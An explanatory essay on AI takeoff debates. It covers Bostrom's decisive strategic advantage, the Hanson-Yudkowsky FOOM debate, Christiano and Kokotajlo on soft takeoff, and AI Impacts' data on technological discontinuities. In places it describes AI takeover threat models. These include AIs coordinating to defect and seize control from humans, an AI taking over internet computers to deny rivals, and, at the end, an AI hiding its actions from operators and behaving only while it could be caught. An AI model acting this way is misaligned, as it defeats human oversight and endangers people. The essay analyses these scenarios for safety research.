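# Could one AI project pull decisively ahead of the rest? The argument from technology diffusion and its critics

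## The single-project picture and the argument against it

People who expect AI systems to surpass human beings disagree about who would then control them. Some expect a single developer to pull so far ahead during a burst of rapid progress that everyone else combined could not resist it. Others expect many developers to advance side by side, much as firms and countries did in the Industrial Revolution, with none able to dominate. The second group argues largely from history, in which powerful technologies have tended to spread through sale, imitation and theft before their inventors could use them to dominate everyone else.

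In this argument, a *project* is an organisation, or a tightly controlled group of organisations, that develops AI under unified direction. A company or a government programme can be a project, but the AI industry as a whole cannot, because nobody directs it.

### Where the picture comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The term is now used a little more loosely to mean rapid growth in AI capability that happens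 because AI systems do the work of improving AI. Good's argument doesn't mention rivals, and it applies equally well whether such machines have one owner or many.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to make Good's claim quantitative. He asked how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its abilities to improve itself, and he expressed the answer with *k*, a symbol from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. By analogy, an AI soon stalls if each improvement yields less than an equal further improvement (Yudkowsky's "fizzle"). A value slightly above 1 gives steady compound growth like that of the world economy ("combustion"). A value well above 1, with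 quick reinvestment, gives the intelligence explosion, in which the AI rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

The delay between rounds matters as much as *k* itself. The first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at *k* = 1.0006 and doubled its neutron output every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons were emitted late. If the neutrons emitted immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offered the reactor as a simple process to think with, not as evidence about AI.

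*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky sketched two extreme versions. In an "extremely local" takeoff, the first AI to pass the threshold does so through an algorithmic improvement that no other project has. Its nearest competitor may be only seven days behind, but in that time the leader improves enough to shut down or restrict any rival it chooses. In an "extremely global" takeoff, many similar AIs trade improvements with one another and none can pull far ahead. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected very large returns on self-improvement. He and Hanson had already debated the point at length in 2008. The local version is the *single-project picture*, in which one project undergoes an intelligence explosion largely by itself and comes out able to dominate everyone else. The opposite is a *distributed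 takeoff*, in which many projects advance together and none gets far ahead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the remaining vocabulary. In chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, he considered whether one project will get to dictate the future. Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project gets one if its lead in capability over everybody else becomes large enough, and a faster takeoff makes the lead larger. Bostrom observed that in some historical technology races the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. He argued that such a lead might be enough even if a second project begins its takeoff before the first has finished. When progress accelerates,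 a project that started slightly later can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

The leader might then set up a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The word does not imply tyranny, since a world democracy could be a singleton. A single AI could also be one.

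### The objection in five premises

A compact statement of the case against all this comes from someone who wrote it down in order to dispute it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Lawfare introduces as a former OpenAI researcher and executive director of the AI Futures Project, had several times heard people dismiss the single-project picture as unrealistic. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased what they told him. Broken into premises, it runs:

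1. Discontinuities are very rare. (A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of technology equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate.)
2. No single project is at all likely to out-innovate everyone else put together.
3. Growth will instead resemble the Industrial Revolution: continuous, spread among many projects and factions, and shared through trade and the theft of technology.
4. There will always be other projects, and other AIs, that are only slightly less powerful than the leader.
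5. Coalitions will form to counterbalance whatever technological advantage the leader has.

So no project or AI should be expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

If discontinuities are rare, a project is unlikely to suddenly gain a capability that nobody else can match. It might still get ahead gradually, by out-inventing everyone else year after year, and the comparison with the rest of the world is meant to rule this out. Kokotajlo recounted how the exchange usually goes. Someone objects that taking over the world would require more innovative power than the rest of the world has. He answers that a superintelligence would have exactly that. The objector replies that the rest of the world will also be going through an intelligence explosion, and a faster one than any single project could manage, so a project that pulled ahead would need to have been out-innovating everyone else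 combined before the explosion began. No AI developer appears even close to doing that. Kokotajlo, however, did not think a project would need that earlier lead to pull ahead.

The Industrial Revolution premise introduces the argument's mechanism, *diffusion*, which is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge needed to build it, from its first holder to others. The claim that rivals will always be close behind follows only if diffusion is quick enough to matter while the leader is still advancing. If the leader does get somewhat ahead, a coalition of rivals could still counter it, but only if they notice in time, manage to cooperate, and are stronger together than the leader is alone.

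Kokotajlo noted that supporters of this view often cite the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a short dissent to Grace's reading group in 2014. Christiano's argument is more careful than the paraphrase. He wrote that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or in wartime stay within one country or coalition. A small group with a technological advantage still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the advantage is large enough to outweigh the group's small size. The group also has a strong motive to sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Selling is riskier in wartime because it may strengthen an enemy, but Christiano still expected allies to pool their technology until at most a handful of competing factions remained.

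He concluded from this that anyone who thinks AI will give one group a decisive strategic advantage has to explain why AI is an unusual technology. The main explanation he found in Bostrom's book was an abrupt increase in productivity, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. He allowed that there might be other mechanisms peculiar to AI, but said nobody had yet explored them in enough depth to persuade a sceptic. In the discussion below his piece, he suggested another mechanism, an abrupt change in the relative value of different resources. If AI research suddenly went from being a small part of the economy to the most valuable part, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them. He thought this unlikely too, and said that without rapid changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

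Starting with a base rate from past technologies is reasonable, but its usefulness depends on how closely AI resembles them. An AI that improves AI may be unusual because it could design its successors, whereas steam engines helped to make better steam engines but did not design them.

By 2019 Christiano's slogan for the future he expected was "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Taken literally, this means that a century's worth of change would happen in one to ten years. The slogan describes only the pace of change. The paraphrased objection also relies on the old pattern of many competing firms and nations continuing, which needs a separate argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021) quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease. He doubted that anything as small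 as a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that small entities quite often gain control of large ones. He had in mind a corporation, already controlled by its AIs, that captures the United States government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism backed by better technology.

In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo accepted the slogan but disputed the conclusion. Even in the kind of future the slogan describes, he put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He described the post as argument by analogy and said he was not very confident in it. He promised an improved version within two weeks but never published it, and later added a note saying he had found a big mistake while writing the new version. In his 2021 review, he withdrew a key step and called the original argument wrong, but still defended his claims about how large a lead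 would suffice and how common leads of that size are.

### Speed, concentration and use

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: how fast takeoff is, how concentrated it is, and whether a project able to dominate the world would do so.

*Speed* means how much calendar time a takeoff takes. Bostrom's book calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The takeoff Christiano's slogan describes falls in between, and Kokotajlo used "soft takeoff" to mean roughly the same thing.

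*Concentration* is how much of the new capability one project controls. It need not increase with the speed of takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy that runs on software copies of human brains and, as Yudkowsky reports, concluded that the world economy would double every few months. That growth would be fast but spread across the whole economy. Kokotajlo's 2019 post argued for the reverse combination, a comparatively gradual takeoff with one project far in front.

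Fast enough progress does push towards concentration. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a deliberately extreme example, which he doesn't believe himself, in which a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. The runner-up would not find the trick within those five seconds. Grace noted that people who doubt that one project will dictate the future often reject the earlier claim that a single project could plausibly overtake the rest of the world in less than a month.

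The single-project picture also requires control to be concentrated. Grace pointed out that all the copies of one AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because the copies might work for different owners. She regarded this as the usual outcome for new technologies. A developer that sells its system to every government and company may become very rich without gaining control over any of them.

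*Use* comes last. A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, and its holder may be too cautious or too scrupulous to use it, or may try and fail through bad luck. Bostrom thought a superintelligence more likely than a human group to turn such an advantage into a singleton, partly because of their attitudes to risk. One participant in Grace's reading group said that the United States would probably have refused a 50-50 gamble between global hegemony and destruction, whereas an AI without that aversion might think it worth taking. An estimate like Kokotajlo's 30% is therefore only for having the ability, and the probability that somebody takes over the world is presumably lower.

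### What hangs on the answer

For people worried about misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend), the degree of concentration affects where safety work has to succeed. In a local takeoff the winner takes all, so safety work has to succeed at the leading project. In a global takeoff, Yudkowsky argued, partial success has some value, because people still get some of the benefit if only some of the AIs care about human beings. Somebody must still have solved the technical problem before takeoff begins.

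Concentrating power in one project also creates a danger from the people who control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists both takeover by a misaligned AI and "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence. Kokotajlo worried about an unaligned AI inside the leading project and did not expect a human group to seize the world. He could also imagine a better outcome, in which a project that had aligned its AI chose not to dominate and helped the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised attempts to build human-level AI.

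A distributed takeoff could also end badly. The forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* largely supports the common view that slow takeoff is safer, but with reservations. Yudkowsky's global scenario leaves ordinary people in a weak position, because AIs can easily share improved algorithms with one another but human brains can't use them. By the time of his 2021 review, Kokotajlo himself thought the most plausible catastrophe was a version of one that Christiano had described. In that scenario, which doesn't require any project to lead the others, powerful AI systems in many places decide that the time has come to defect and form a coalition that takes control from humans.

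## What lets one competitor pull far ahead of the others

Competition usually leaves the losers in business. The best phone maker, for example, earns more than the second best but rarely gets so far ahead that the others might as well stop. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts in which the two argued in late 2008 about whether AI would be an exception. ("Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in an AI's capability.) Much of the exchange concerns other examples, such as lawnmowers, the computer mouse and the first molecules that copied themselves. Hanson wanted a general account of why some winners get further ahead than others, and Yudkowsky had to explain why AI would break the usual pattern.

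Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented effects. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and judged that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### UberTool and Engelbart

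Hanson began with tools that help people improve other tools. Sometimes these tools form a loop, as when precise screws make better lathes and better lathes cut more precise screws. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set improves quickly until the easy gains run out. Hanson thought that at most three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

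He then asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool pitching to a venture capitalist. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually well. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The possible payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that UberTool had even that much of a chance. Yudkowsky answered that it would need something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought an advance on the scale of farming would be too small.

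The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, email, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text that the web later used. But his team didn't displace anyone, and it dispersed after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

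Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users, which a small team working alone doesn't have.

We can't tell from one failed project how often such projects fail, and Engelbart's team lost its funding before it had the long uninterrupted run that UberTool's plan requires. His case is still some evidence against the idea that a single project could pull far ahead. He understood what computers would be good for long before most people did, yet his tools don't seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving those same tools.

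### What widens the gap and what narrows it

To generalise from this, Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower and asked how much better the best mower would be than the second best, the average or the worst. The main factors he listed as affecting the answer are below.

| Factor | Effect on the gap | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Resource differences | Wider | Firms with unequal money, staff or equipment tend to perform unequally |
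| Cumulative advantage | Wider | Winning one round helps a firm win the next |
| "Lumpy" design | Wider | If quality turns on a few crucial choices, one firm can get them right while the others get them wrong |
| Cheap first grabs | Wider | The first firm to seize a valuable, easily defended resource gains a further advantage |
| Mutual dependence | Narrower | A winner that buys inputs from other firms passes some of its gains to them |
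| Information leaks | Narrower | Rivals copy the best product |
| Shared standards | Narrower | Rivals that build in similar ways can understand and use what leaks |

As more firms enter, the best one beats the average by more but the runner-up by less. A project pulls decisively ahead only if it has a large lead over the runner-up, so more competitors make this less likely, other things being equal.

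The factors also depend on one another. A leaked design is of little use to a rival whose products work on different principles, so leaks matter most when firms share standards. Legal barriers can weaken the effects of both leaks and shared standards by preventing firms from sharing information or inputs.

Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He argued that competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance, and that they will share less if they hold different values or see the contest as a race to a single prize. For this reason, he thought rival AI projects were less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists. He also distinguished a good design, which many people can use at once, from computing power, which an AI can deny to other AIs by taking over the poorly defended computers on the internet and keeping them out.

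The addition Yudkowsky cared about most was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. A company's lawnmowers don't help it design the next lawnmower, but an AI developer's output might be a better AI researcher. He used recursivity and cumulative advantage to explain why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the concept and didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

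### Replicators, brains, farming and industry

Both men looked for guidance in the largest transitions in the history of life. Hanson counted four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. After each one, growth settled at a much faster rate. He thought another transition might be overdue, after which the economy would double every week to every month. He also put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as it had at a quarter to a half.

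The gains from the great transitions were much more unequal in some cases than in others. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry produced far smaller differences between winners and losers. Hanson attributed the smaller differences mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards, and thought this was a good sign for the next transition. A hunter can watch a farmer sow and harvest and can take some seed, but a chimpanzee can watch a human all day and learn very little of what makes humans powerful.

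Yudkowsky thought farming and industry were the wrong comparison, because the same kind of human brain was doing the inventing before and after each. He thought the only event of comparable size was the appearance of the first replicator, the first molecule or set of molecules to make copies of itself. Before that, he wrote, nothing in the universe carried out a cumulative search for better designs. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did nothing to make the next star better. The replicator made imperfect copies, and some of the errors happened to copy themselves better, so improvements could build on one another. Everything alive today descends from that replicator, which had no outside competitors to trade improvements with.

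That last feature limits the comparison. The first replicator had only rocks and tidal pools to compete with, whereas a leading AI project would compete with other projects running the same kind of search, perhaps only slightly less well. Human brains are a better analogy for Yudkowsky's purpose, because other primates also had brains and were left far behind. But those primates could not learn what humans had learned. Human groups could learn from each other, and new methods did spread among them. The transitions therefore support different conclusions depending on whether the runner-up can learn what the leader knows.

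The two men also disagreed about whether history could settle the matter. Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend past a change in whatever produces it. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, held for decades while human engineers designed the chips. If minds running a million times faster took over the design work, he would expect the pace to change. Hanson replied that two things can differ in almost every detail and still be alike in the ways relevant to a particular question. For example, a hammer's length and the mass of its head determine how hard it hits, but its length and conductivity are what matter when deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. He thought economists who study growth had already worked out which features are relevant to innovation.

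Yudkowsky replied that picking out the relevant features already requires a view about causes. He was right, but this doesn't refute Hanson's argument. "Information leaked more" is a causal claim, and people can check whether it is also true of AI.

### Growing alone

Hanson's other main argument is that nothing in a modern economy grows by itself. A firm buys most of what it uses from other firms. New York could not have become rich through internal changes alone, because it needed people to move there and the rest of the world to trade with it. In his chapter "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky is economic self-sufficiency), Hanson argued that futurists tend to imagine machines and communities far more self-sufficient than real ones. He therefore expected a distributed takeoff.

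Hanson later compared the mistake to misunderstanding industry before it existed. Someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have imagined one blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make everyone submit to him. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson thought "intelligence" was similarly a name for being good at many mental tasks, which requires many good parts, so no single improvement would raise all of it.

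Growth can also make a project harder to coordinate. *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hanson's point that a rapidly improving system would have to be extremely good at managing its "now-enormous internal coordination problems". Such problems are one reason large firms don't absorb the whole economy. Copies of one AI might coordinate more easily than employees do, but the concern applies to any project that tries to produce internally everything it would otherwise get from others.

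Yudkowsky replied that a mind able to rewrite itself, unlike a city or a firm, could change the processes that do its thinking. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he arranged the causes of human achievement in levels. Evolution produced the brain, the brain runs mental processes that its owner can't inspect, those processes produce methods such as science, and the methods produce knowledge that people apply to particular problems. A change at an early level affects all the later ones, but firms and cities have always worked near the last level. Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome might have been different if each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised his IQ by a point.

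Self-modification alone isn't enough, as Yudkowsky's own examples show. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and it can be run on itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, which gives it time to find a few more improvements. The total gain then rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and levels off at 25%. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion at a space-fleet war game without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to further improvements, even with Lenat helping to weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options.

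Hanson didn't see why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Many inventions widen the range of things people can improve, and each makes further improvements easier, yet the overall growth rate has very rarely changed. He also doubted Yudkowsky's suggestion that computers had given only about a 10% advantage, even at building better computer tools.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, worked through a case in which output plainly does become input. Suppose a project learns to run emulations, software copies of human brains, for less than it costs to hire people. It can then put copies of its best engineers to work on making emulations cheaper. Let *s* be the accumulated research, *h* the project's hardware and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research accumulates at the rate

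d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

because *e* depends on how much research the project has already done. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes those intervals ten times shorter. If *e* rises faster than that, growth itself speeds up. If it rises more slowly, growth tails off. Shulman expected a project that suddenly got hold of a large share of a nation's computers to see an explosion of software improvement.

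Hanson thought this rested on a basic economic confusion, because an emulated engineer working in-house costs the project the rent an outside customer would have paid. If firms gained so much by supplying themselves, they would join huge cooperatives and buy from one another at cost. In practice, conglomerates often do worse than the same businesses run separately. Shulman answered that while only one project knows how to make cheap emulations, it gets a far better return on research spending than anyone else, and selling the technology would end that advantage. Hanson's point is sound if the project rents its emulations to anyone, but much weaker if it keeps them, because its rivals must then go on paying human wages for the same work.

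### How the predictions held up

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, a LessWrong reviewer scored the predictions in the book that events had since tested. GPT-4 was then among the strongest AI systems. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but that a reader could reasonably call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

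Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, Lenat's project after EURISKO, in which people enter facts about the world by hand as logical statements. Hanson admired Cyc and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Large language models didn't need them, because they learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. As Zack_M_Davis pointed out on LessWrong, Hanson had expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before ones that could use ordinary human writing. Hanson had also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. General methods went much further than his picture of AI as many separately built parts would suggest.

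Hanson's predictions about computing power held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996. But the modern boom in neural networks began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose developers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than would otherwise have been practical. The reviewer estimated that computing power per training run grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020. By one OpenAI measure, better algorithms made training 44 times more efficient over the same period, though a commenter objected that this measure is weak evidence about software in general.

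Others disputed what the growth in computing power proves. One commenter argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further if given today's papers than if given today's chips, so the bottleneck was working out what to do with the hardware. The commenter also noted that any technology company with the right researchers could usually find the money to get near the frontier. If money were all that mattered, the richest organisations would have controlled the best models.

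Even if Hanson was right about computing power, it could either narrow or widen the gap between competitors. An AI that needs a warehouse of chips can't overtake the world overnight from a basement. But few organisations can afford that many chips, and Hanson's own list includes unequal resources among the things that widen the gap.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AI systems could exchange what they learn. Yudkowsky expected rival designs to be so different that improvements would stay with the system that made them, while Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies. The reviewer sided with Hanson because most leading systems now use one design, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. Several commenters sided with Yudkowsky. They argued that two language models can't simply merge what they know unless they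 began from the same starting point and shared their early training, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch. Other commenters replied that one model can learn from another's outputs, and that researchers have joined vision models to language models at modest cost.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. Human researchers at rival projects can clearly use one another's published methods, which supports Hanson's account of leaks and standards. Yudkowsky was also thinking of improvements that an AI makes to its own mind, and the success of the transformer is little evidence of whether a competitor could use those. Such improvements might matter more than published ones in an intelligence explosion.

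The reviewer left undecided how much accumulated human knowledge matters. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view. Hanson called it very small evidence, since he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly. Language models, by contrast, depend on a large fraction of everything people have written. The reviewer also left undecided how many big insights are needed. Yudkowsky had guessed about ten, perhaps only one or two, while Hanson expected progress to come mostly from many small improvements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which seems to fit Hanson's view. A commenter countered that the main difference was more computing power applied to a very simple idea.

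Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage over Hanson on how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, while Hanson had an obvious advantage on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. The research group AI Impacts recorded Hanson's view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and unlikely to be "lumpy", which fits the first judgement. The commenter thought it reasonable to postpone judgement on most other questions because Yudkowsky expected AI development to change a great deal by the time an intelligence explosion began.

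## Whether sudden jumps in capability are rare

The objection to the single-project picture starts from the claim that discontinuities are very rare. AI Impacts tried to check this by counting discontinuities in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. Kokotajlo, who disputes the objection, was one of the investigation's four main authors.

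### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers began with inventions that looked like sudden breakthroughs, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton. For each invention they chose a measure of performance (for the gin, pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day) and gathered historical figures. They then extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or as steady percentage growth, and calculated how many years ahead of it each new figure was.

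Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers noted every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. Old data are often sparse, and an irregular trend can make a jump look large by chance, so Grace also called a jump robust if she judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

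Fifteen of the 38 trends contained at least one large jump. There were 39 large jumps in all, but only 14 were robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can cause jumps in several trends at once.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
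| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
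| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

These figures probably overstate how common jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain them. It therefore treats the results as a loose upper bound. It also examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction.

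Whether the premise holds depends on whether "rare" refers to how often jumps happen or how much progress they contribute. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculated that a trend had on average one large robust jump per thousand years, so a jump in any particular year is unlikely. But those jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in the trends, so an explanation of how technology reached its present level can't ignore them. Grace wrote that discontinuities had turned out to be more common than she previously thought, though still not that common.

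The ten-year cutoff is a bigger problem when we apply the results to AI. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, was a few years ahead of the previous trend, and the best chess program of 2008 was about four years ahead, so neither counts as a discontinuity. Yet a project that suddenly moved three or four years ahead of every other AI developer might be very hard to catch. The study shows that century-sized jumps are uncommon, but it provides little evidence about jumps of a few years, which could matter here.

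### What the jumps were jumps in

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case, and the one people most often compare with AI. Over about a thousand years, the best conventional explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress at previous rates. Assuming a straight-line trend, or ignoring the early figure for gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

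Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to make an explosion, however, and they certainly weren't thousands of times cheaper. AI Impacts estimated that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. Making one more bomb of the 1946 type cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if one spreads the cost of the whole wartime project over the nine bombs built by then. The TNT price understates the cost of a conventional bomb because it covers only the explosive.

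AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible reason. People search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and they usually find plenty of small ones, so progress there tends to be smooth. Militaries care more about cost than about power per kilogram. This fits the rest of the data, in which trends in what Grace called product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while all the other trends averaged 0.7. Some of the record-breakers weren't much use. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

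Still, cost per ton of TNT may be the wrong measure. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compared nuclear bombs with firebombing by cost per death. He estimated that the bombs were competitive during the war, even with development costs included, and about ten times cheaper by 1950. A commenter objected that no measure of cost captures the military change, since one aircraft could now do to a city what had previously taken a whole bombing campaign. The same weapon therefore counts as a leap of thousands of years, a gradual improvement over about five years, or a new kind of warfare, depending on the measure.

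Some jumps occur when smooth progress reaches a threshold. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, and their speed and range improved for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop, about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace noted that intercontinental missiles followed a similar pattern. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

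Nuclear weapons are not a straightforward guide to AI. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that people conflate two different events. One is a single reactor going from nearly inert to highly active, which is the event in Yudkowsky's comparison. The other is the leap in explosive power, which came mostly from the fact that atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds. An AI developer could have a transition like the first without a leap like the second if its systems began to improve themselves but each improvement was modest.

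### A worse version first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made the best-known argument for expecting smooth progress in AI, which doesn't depend on counting past jumps. He argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a very capable AI before anyone builds an incredibly capable one. The very capable AI would transform the economy and give its owners great military power before the incredibly capable one arrived.

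Christiano predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. He called this a slow takeoff, though it is slow only compared with the alternative. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

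The weaker version bears on whether one project could pull ahead because developers can profit from less capable systems. Christiano argued that if a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that could merely transform it. The earlier spender would collect six months of extraordinary profits. A rival could also have bought a large military advantage earlier and used it to take the leader's property. A project that waited for the decisive system would therefore find that others had already used less decisive ones.

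The human brain is the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours and almost none of our power, so a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in results. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that abilities not under selection can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise steadily.

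### When the weaker version changes nothing

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky was willing to accept that a weaker version would come first, but objected that it might not matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile of uranium and graphite almost did, and it produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky also asked which company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value.

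Having most of a system's parts doesn't give you most of its performance. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added little to what it took from earlier AI research, yet Yudkowsky thought it clearly broke the trend in computer Go. An AI's effects on the world also don't change smoothly with its performance. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would catch it if it didn't, while one that can hide everything has no such reason. The two might be built hours apart and act completely differently.

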